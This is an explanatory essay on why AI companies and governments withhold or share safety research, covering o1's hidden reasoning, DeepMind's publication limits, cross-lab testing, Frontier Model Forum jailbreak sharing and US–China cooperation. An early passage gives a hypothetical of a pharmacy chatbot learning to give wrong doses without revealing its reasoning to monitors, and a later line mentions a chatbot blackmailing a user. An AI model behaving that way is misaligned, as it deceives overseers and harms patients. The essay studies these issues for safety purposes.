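Anthropic's rule of keeping its capability research secret is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that cared only about profit would do the same. Its safety papers are better evidence. Anthropic published the study of induction heads that later helped others design H3, and OpenAI researchers published the human labels from their work on process supervision, so neither company withholds every safety result that could help others build better models.

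OpenAI was more open about its commercial motives when it released o1 in September 2024. The model writes out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", before it answers, but OpenAI shows users only a model-written summary. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes this decision to factors including user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble.

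Developers may keep a model's reasoning secret so that it stays useful for safety monitoring. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot reasons that a customer will not notice a wrong dose. Engineers who read this can correct the fault. But if they train the chatbot to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules, it may learn to give the wrong dose without writing down why. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid training the reasoning this way, and it did not want to show users untrained reasoning that might break its rules.

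OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took it to mean that the company did not want others to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. This is plausible because each chain of thought is a worked example that another model could learn to imitate. Willison, who builds software with language models, was unhappy with the decision.

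The monitoring argument is a reason to hide the reasoning from ordinary customers, but not from a few safety researchers outside OpenAI. Outsiders may need a model's chain of thought to make safety findings, though it is not a finding itself. OpenAI has been more willing to share its methods for studying chains of thought. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

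### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

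DPTribune, citing the Washington Post, described a similar Google policy that predated the reported rules. It let researchers publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. This is good evidence of a commercial motive for delaying publication of AI research in general, but the evidence about safety research is weaker.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back papers that showed weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers never got permission to be published. Google would have an obvious reason to hide its own weak results, but its reasons for hiding OpenAI's are less clear, since bad news about a competitor might bring in customers. Perhaps it did not want OpenAI to publish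 Google's faults in return.

Carlini, who studies security flaws in AI models, left DeepMind for Anthropic about a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish his only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs. He thought DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs.

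Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, so his account does not establish why his papers met resistance. His remarks about press releases and legal briefs suggest the company was worried about its reputation and legal position as well as competitors. He was explaining why he had left, so his account warrants some caution. But he gave his name, praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and described his own experience, so it deserves more weight than an anonymous remark.

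The restrictions may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reported on an analysis by the firm Zeki. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. They inferred this from the timing, and better pay or more interesting projects could also explain the departures. If Zeki is right, rules meant to keep ideas from competitors also helped those competitors hire people who can use their DeepMind experience in their new jobs.

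Google has also been late to publish information it had promised. At an international summit in 2024, it and other companies committed to reporting publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how developers built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. It may have decided to hide something, or it may simply have been rushing. The delay mattered more to users than a late research paper would have, because they were already using the model.

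Carlini expected Anthropic to be more open about safety. As he understood it, the company kept model training and product design private, but published safety research because everyone needed to be safe and nobody yet knew how. He acknowledged receiving some special treatment and did not know whether someone else could get the same assurances.

Five months later, he and seven co-authors gave a more complicated account in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that companies like Anthropic did a significant share of all work on alignment evaluations internally, and published it after long delays or not at all. They thought this made it harder for researchers to learn from one another and easier for them to miss things.

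### Testing a competitor's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could work, and they exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

Anthropic's main test used an AI agent to invent situations and hold thousands of long conversations with the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. But Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. Anthropic's models also refused to answer up to 70%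 of the questions in tests of whether models make things up.

Each company published its competitor's weaknesses with the competitor's agreement, whereas DeepMind had reportedly held back similar findings about OpenAI. The agreement probably made publication easier because each company knew the other would face the same scrutiny.

Neither company revealed much that would help the other build a more capable model. Each tested the other's models through the same API that any software developer can use, so it could see what the models did but not how they had been trained. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden partly for competitive reasons.

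OpenAI's risk was also limited because, by the time the results came out, it had launched GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the faults Anthropic had found. Companies may be more willing to let a competitor test models they are about to replace. Testing a new model before release would be more useful to the public, but it would also let the competitor see the model's capabilities early.

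Bowman and colleagues said that Anthropic was also working to release some of its testing tools, including the agent that invents situations. Other developers could then test their models without an agreement with Anthropic. Such a tool reaches more developers than a joint exercise, though a developer could train a model to do well on the published test without making it safer.

### The Frontier Model Forum

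The main permanent channel between the leading companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that started in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced that all of them had signed a voluntary agreement, which dates from March 2025. It covers:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks.
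- Attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping people to make biological weapons.

If testers at one company find a question that makes a chatbot name a lethal dose, they can therefore warn the other five without publishing the question. Under the agreement, the recipients may use the warning to improve their safeguards or tests, or to create training examples that correct a known safety fault, but not to improve their models in general. These limits appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

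The limits are meant to make a competitor safer without making it stronger. They would be hard to enforce, since an engineer who learns something for one purpose cannot forget it when she works on another. But much of the information consists of warnings, such as lists of jailbreaks, and a list of jailbreaks will not help anyone build a much more capable model. Reports of dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, because they can show competitors how far ahead a company is.

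The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives no example of a fault that a company corrected this way. The Forum represents the companies whose cooperation it describes, so outside confirmation would be welcome. The Forum plans to admit other developers to the arrangement and to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

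According to the Forum, companies stop sharing when they fear that it will lead to penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors that exchange information can be suspected of fixing the market. The Forum built its sharing system to comply with that law and to protect members' intellectual property. It also asks governments not to make companies report an event to a regulator merely because they have shared it with one another, arguing that companies will otherwise share less.

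This request is reasonable for minor faults and near misses, but it also benefits companies that would rather not report. The Forum accepts that the law can require reports of serious incidents, so the disagreement will mostly be about which incidents count as serious.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) raises the concern that competition will push companies to develop models faster than safeguards, and recommends that they coordinate and collaborate on safety research. This could keep them from each solving the same problem, but it would require them to explain more of their methods than exchanging warnings does.

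Companies can also share information with one another to keep something from a common rival. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a marketing page with advice for businesses that buy AI, says, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum for this purpose in April 2026. They reportedly exchange ways of detecting Chinese attempts at "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a better one. The page is a weak source, but if the claim is accurate, a channel that helps American companies make each other safer also helps them protect their lead over Chinese ones.

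Companies have less choice about sharing when an accident harms somebody else. OpenAI could hardly have kept the July 2026 break-in secret, since Hugging Face had disclosed it first. In August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published an account. By then, OpenAI's first public disclosure had already made a competitor safer by leading Anthropic to discover its own incidents.

### Contacts between the United States and China

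American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that this cooperation extends to AI safety. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field, and has kept that position since. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

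Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because their data for those years were incomplete. Their figures therefore mostly describe the time before ChatGPT, when AI was a less pressing subject for both governments. The jointly written papers are open to everyone, so joint authorship does not mean that Americans gave Chinese colleagues anything they withheld from others. But co-authors can pass on know-how that never appears in their papers.

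American companies have also had close ties with China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and in 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. Developers around the world adopted the idea, so an American company's investment in China advanced AI generally. American joint ventures helped China's technology industry grow, especially in semiconductors. An American official could take this history as evidence that cooperation is beneficial, or that it helps a rival catch up.

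The governments have exchanged much less. The US and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials held a separate dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

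Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which countries pursue a common aim separately, and collaboration, in which they work on it together. The nuclear agreement is coordination, because both sides promised to keep people in charge without having to explain how their systems work. The American and British government AI safety institutes have collaborated by testing a model together, which the United States is not known to have done with its rival. An incident channel might require somewhat more openness than the nuclear promise, since a useful warning has to describe what went wrong.

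The United States is cautious partly because it wants to stay ahead, and it restricts exports of advanced chips to China explicitly to protect its advantage in AI. It also worries about military use, so American researchers who want to work with foreign colleagues may have to check them against sanctions lists and look into their military connections. Bucknall and colleagues object that these general checks take little account of the technology involved. A project on counting the chips in a data centre may go through much the same procedure as one on whether AI can help make a virus, although their risks are very different. Governments disclose little about how they weigh the risks of their own joint projects.

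China also has reasons to be cautious. When a government openly tries to keep China behind in AI, Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that its safety proposals have the same purpose. Joint tests could show the Americans what Chinese models are still bad at, and either side could put a backdoor in jointly built software. Like the Chinese general who asked for a letter about the nuclear weapons laboratories' earlier work, Chinese AI researchers might also want some assurance that nobody will later call their cooperation spying.

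### Evidence about motives

The reasons for secrecy are clearest where an organisation has given them itself:

| Decision | What outsiders could not see | Reasons | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Most new research | Possible capability gains, speed, freedom to think | MIRI |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Most capability research | Not wanting to speed up AI progress | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2024 | o1's raw reasoning | Monitoring, user experience, competitive advantage | OpenAI |
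| DeepMind, 2025 | Some papers, for months or altogether | Competition and, apparently, embarrassment | Mostly anonymous staff, through the press |

OpenAI is the only organisation in the table that has itself named competition as a reason, and it was talking about a model's reasoning. None of the four has said that it withheld a safety method because a rival would gain capability from it. DeepMind may have come closest, since Carlini had trouble publishing security research there, but he did not say that competition was the reason. A company with this motive would be unlikely to announce it, though, because customers and governments would think badly of it for keeping a way of preventing accidents to itself to make more money.

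*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted safety papers published by three leading companies but could not include their unpublished work. It suggests that some work may go unpublished because publishing could put a company at a commercial disadvantage, or because researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, reports that several sources told its author that leading companies keep some safety research to themselves. The author was confident that this was true but much less confident about the reasons, and thought that harmless explanations might be enough to account for it.

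Suppose a team finds a way to make a pharmacy's chatbot give a third fewer wrong doses. Writing a paper would take two months. The company's lawyers want to remove the details of the training data, and the managers notice that the paper would reveal how often the chatbot used to be wrong. The team gives up and starts another project. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from a decision to keep the method from competitors, and the team members themselves might disagree about why they didn't publish.

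*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Many expected companies to keep such models to themselves. The reasons they discussed included protecting a competitive advantage (12 interviews), limited computing power (10), and security or the spread of dangerous capabilities (six). One researcher estimated that $100,000 worth of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company might then keep a model private simply because it could use its computers more profitably than by serving customers. Other interviewees expected public release, partly because companies need the money.

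These forecasts were about future models, not about what companies had done with safety findings, but they suggest that many researchers see competition as a major reason for secrecy. The same researchers might expect companies to be more open about safety, because most safety findings are much less useful to a competitor than a model that speeds up research.

Companies have a commercial reason to share safety research more openly than capabilities research. A customer whose chatbot cannot solve her problem may switch to a competitor's, but one whose chatbot blackmails her may stop using chatbots altogether, which would hurt every company's business. Serious failures are also rare, so a company with a safer model may struggle to prove this to buyers and would gain little from keeping its method secret. This reasoning is weaker for everyday faults. A pharmacy can tell within weeks which of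 two chatbots makes more mistakes about doses, so the company with the better one may prefer to keep its method secret.

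## Deciding which safety findings can be shared

MIRI kept its findings private by default, while Carlini thought research on security flaws should be open by default. Either rule is easy to follow, but safety findings vary too much for one rule to suit them all. Sharing a way to count the chips in a data centre would help a rival far less than sharing a new training method. Some researchers have therefore suggested what to consider in each case, either for governments planning joint work or for a researcher writing a single paper.

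### Four questions for a joint project

For a joint project between rivals, the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify come down to four questions:

- Would it advance AI capabilities everywhere?
- Would it help the rival more than the leader?
- Would it expose secrets about other important technologies?
- Would it give a partner an opening to do harm?

They applied these questions to four areas of safety work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the equipment behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

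| Area | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps the rival more? | Exposes other secrets? | Creates an opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims and doesn't improve systems | Minimal: partners can check only properties both already know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into hardware may reveal its design | Minimal to moderate: a hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
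| Protocols | Minimal: partners write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what both know | Minimal: partners can avoid sensitive topics | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: it also serves capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it too, but partners might notice | Moderate: it may build on existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or tamper with software |
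| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: they measure models, but can reveal ways to get more out of them | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those ways | Moderate: biological and cyber tests need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model |

Verification gets lower ratings than evaluation partly because it reveals less. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model was trained on, while a verifier checks the developer's claim that it was trained on a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

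The low ratings have exceptions. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about. A partner could also hide a flaw in a verification method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

Protocols have the lowest ratings, but countries and companies have used international standards to favour themselves. Under World Trade Organisation rules, countries should use international standards in place of their own. This has helped Chinese organisations hold foreign companies in China to standards that Chinese organisations had largely pushed through. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as the exception. Some protocols are also closely related to secret information. For example, countries could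 agree on a general standard for protecting model weights, but each would have to keep its own security measures secret.

Some projects in the areas with higher ratings are safer. Partners can share general testing software, such as the UK's Inspect, without describing any national computer system, and tests for false or biased answers require no knowledge of weapons. But a technique for getting a model's best performance in a test can be just as useful outside the test. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have this in their standing instructions.

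Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their list of risks may be incomplete, and they did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. This is a large gap, because a project that carries almost no risk can still be nearly useless. For example, two rivals could agree on a form for reporting AI accidents without learning anything that would help prevent them.

Another weakness is that several low ratings depend on leaving out the difficult cases. Protocols are rated low-risk because partners can avoid sensitive topics, and verification because partners can limit it to what both sides already know about. Avoiding sensitive topics is good advice for someone designing a project, but it doesn't show that protocols in general are safe to work on together. The sensitive topics may also be the ones rivals most need to agree on.

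The ratings also can't be added up, because one severe risk could be enough to rule out a project whose other risks are minimal. A leader could instead treat each question as a possible veto, then weigh the remaining risks against the benefit of a safer rival. The four questions leave out how soon the rival would have made the same discovery alone, which can decide whether sharing is worthwhile.

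### Counting computation and testing biological knowledge

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to tell each other about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would need a way to prove how much computing power a run had used. The simplest proof is an upper limit:

most calculations possible = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds

As a hypothetical example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second could do at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, which is below the limit. An inspector who can confirm the number of chips, their speed and the dates doesn't need to see the model. With 20,000 chips, the maximum would be 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is above the limit, so the inspector would also need a trustworthy record of how much work the chips had done.

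Such a method probably wouldn't advance capabilities, because counting calculations doesn't improve a model. An exact count might help the rival a little if it revealed how much computing power the leader's best model had needed. The partners could avoid this by reporting only whether a run had exceeded the limit.

Secrets are a greater concern. Inspectors might see them on site, and building a meter into a chip could require details of the chip's design. A partner who helped design the meter might also make it report too little. Publishing the meter's design would make this harder, and spot checks on chip shipments could catch some cheating that the meter missed. Bucknall and colleagues note that these methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Even so, the two countries could start developing a meter together before deciding whether to let inspectors into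 their data centres.

A joint test of a model's biological knowledge is harder to justify. Suppose the same two countries tested whether a new model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The test would not improve the model, though developers sometimes treat a difficult test as a target. It could help the rival more, because the testers might have to share their best techniques for drawing out a model's knowledge. A rival that wanted a model with dangerous knowledge could also use the scores to measure its progress. The questions and answers might contain knowledge that neither government wants to share, and a rival with privileged access could tamper with the model.

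The countries could reduce these risks by jointly studying how to make tests reliable, for instance by checking whether a model saw the questions in training. Each could then test its own models with its own secret questions. But each would have to take the other's word for the results unless it could verify them. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on audits whose results others can confirm and early trials of secure systems that keep test questions private.

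Companies can find joint testing easier. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* quotes the co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, on how the industry can set a standard for safety and collaboration while competing for money, talent and users.

### When one researcher decides

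Anyone can read a published paper, whereas a joint project has a known partner. In 2023, two safety researchers suggested how interpretability researchers might decide whether to publish their work. One of the two explained in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that they wrote these suggestions partly out of concern about H3.

The two researchers mainly weighed how much a finding would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities. Authors can rarely measure either effect, so the researchers used the type of finding as a guide. They considered basic insights into neural networks the riskiest, because these could change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting whether a model represents a particular concept seemed less risky. Further evidence for something already known, such as another example of a mechanism inside a model, carried very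 little risk.

They advised authors to be cautious by default, because nobody can take back a finding once it is online, and to consider whom the work needs to reach. A private document reaches a few trusted colleagues. A post on an AI safety forum reaches more people, many of them worried about the dangers, while a machine learning conference paper reaches many people who don't share that worry. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community, so a wide audience is often unnecessary. But authors who limit their audience give up recognition, which newcomers need most, and the chance to draw other scientists into the field.

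They thought an author learns little about what a major paper would do from publishing five minor ones without harm, because they expected a few findings to account for most of the effects of research. They did not want beginners to worry much about this, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

One colleague thought that researchers should publish almost all interpretability work and that the field had much more important things to worry about. A commenter argued that publishing must help interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. The two researchers had cited much the same imbalance as a reason for caution, since most readers of a widely read paper will care more about capabilities.

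Authors deciding whether to share a finding should ask how useful it would be to a typical person in safety research and in capability research, not how many people work in each. A finding that saves everyone a month speeds up both fields by the same proportion. One that saves an interpretability researcher a month and a capability researcher an hour speeds up safety research by a larger proportion, even if there are 100 times as many capability researchers. Usefulness to a typical person is still difficult to judge, but it at least depends on the finding itself.

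Nanda and Casper thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish. They argued that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, it would often be better to work on something else. This spares researchers from keeping secrets, but only if they can foresee the danger. Olsson and colleagues, for example, could hardly have predicted H3 when they began studying induction heads.

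### Delay and partial release

Authors who decide against immediate publication can wait, leave out dangerous details, or give the full work only to selected people. Researchers at Microsoft have tried all three with a biosecurity finding.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft investigated whether AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software would miss them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, lists a technical report from October 2023. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a fix, which the team distributed to DNA companies around the world. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the report.

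This delay was useful because it gave DNA companies time to update their software before the paper drew attention to the weakness. Waiting is harder to defend when nobody uses the time to fix the problem, since the finding will be just as dangerous when it is published. Such a delay may still protect a commercial lead, as Google DeepMind's reported six-month delays probably did.

Delay can also waste other people's work. If a finding took two researchers six months, and four other teams of the same size repeat the work before it comes out, they will spend four person-years on something already known. A safeguard may also reach some people late because nobody thought to tell them. Any DNA company that Microsoft's team had missed might have kept using the old software until the paper came out.

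The team had trouble with partial release. According to The Tech (2025), *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Readers who can't repeat a study have to trust its authors. In this case they would also have had to accept that nobody had made the redesigned proteins or knew how many would be toxic.

Open scrutiny can correct work that looks sound on its own. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two interpretability papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent. If two companies had done the original studies and kept them private, each might have based a safeguard on a partly wrong answer.

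Outside testers of AI models sometimes face similar limits on what they can publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which testers may publish independently after the company reviews their work and possibly removes parts of it. This can keep dangerous biological details out of print, but the company could also remove something merely embarrassing. Readers would find it hard to tell why something was removed unless someone independent checked the cuts.

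### Choosing whom to trust

*When AI Meets Biology* describes how other scientists can request details that Microsoft's team did not want to publish. They apply to IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biological security, and must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they might be, starting with low-risk summaries.

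*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends basing access to a tool on how risky it is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses this framework alongside a proposal for controlling biological data. The two kinds of control could support each other, since someone refused access to a tool might otherwise train a new one on open data.

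Guest and colleagues suggest that AI safety researchers could share some dual-use findings only with people who are putting safeguards on powerful systems. They mention the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum as organisations that might help. But they add that selective sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it goes against scientific norms and makes a finding harder to check and build on.

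The number of recipients matters too. Suppose that each has a 2% chance of leaking a finding, independently of the others. For n recipients:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a finding, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. A smaller group is less likely to leak the finding, but more likely to leave out a developer who needs the safeguard. It can also exclude capable people who aren't well connected, such as independent researchers, who have no institution to name on an application and may not know anyone who could vouch for them. One commenter on the 2023 interpretability proposals suggested a website where authors could choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission.

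Companies might prefer to share through an intermediary. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought much of the companies' safety research was on scalable oversight, and that they probably didn't want to publish it by default because it was also quite useful for capabilities. Another commenter suggested a trusted intermediary might help pass on the safety-relevant parts, but wasn't sure anyone could separate them from the rest. The intermediary might have nothing harmless to pass on if a method improves supervision and performance in the same way.

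The recipient's job should also affect what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because a system designed for one may be poorly suited to another. For example, an engineer who has to block a jailbreak needs to see it, while a regulator who wants to know how many people were hurt may not need to.

An article in Lawfare suggests that the US Congress could make competition law less of an obstacle to sharing between companies by explicitly protecting cooperation on safety, perhaps with an exemption modelled on the existing one for companies that exchange cybersecurity information. Regulators could instead issue guidance that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition. Either change would make sharing easier, but protecting a closed group of large companies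 could leave smaller competitors further behind.

Such a dispute has already begun over access to models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. A US order in June had given the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models the rules covered, and allowed the government to classify the testing process behind those decisions. According to one source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller companies and open-source developers worried that such arrangements could give the largest firms a market advantage.

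Excluding small companies and open-source developers from shared safety findings could harm safety as well as competition. A small company may have too few staff to find a serious fault itself, so it may need a warning more than its larger competitors do. Open-source developers need that warning before release, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.
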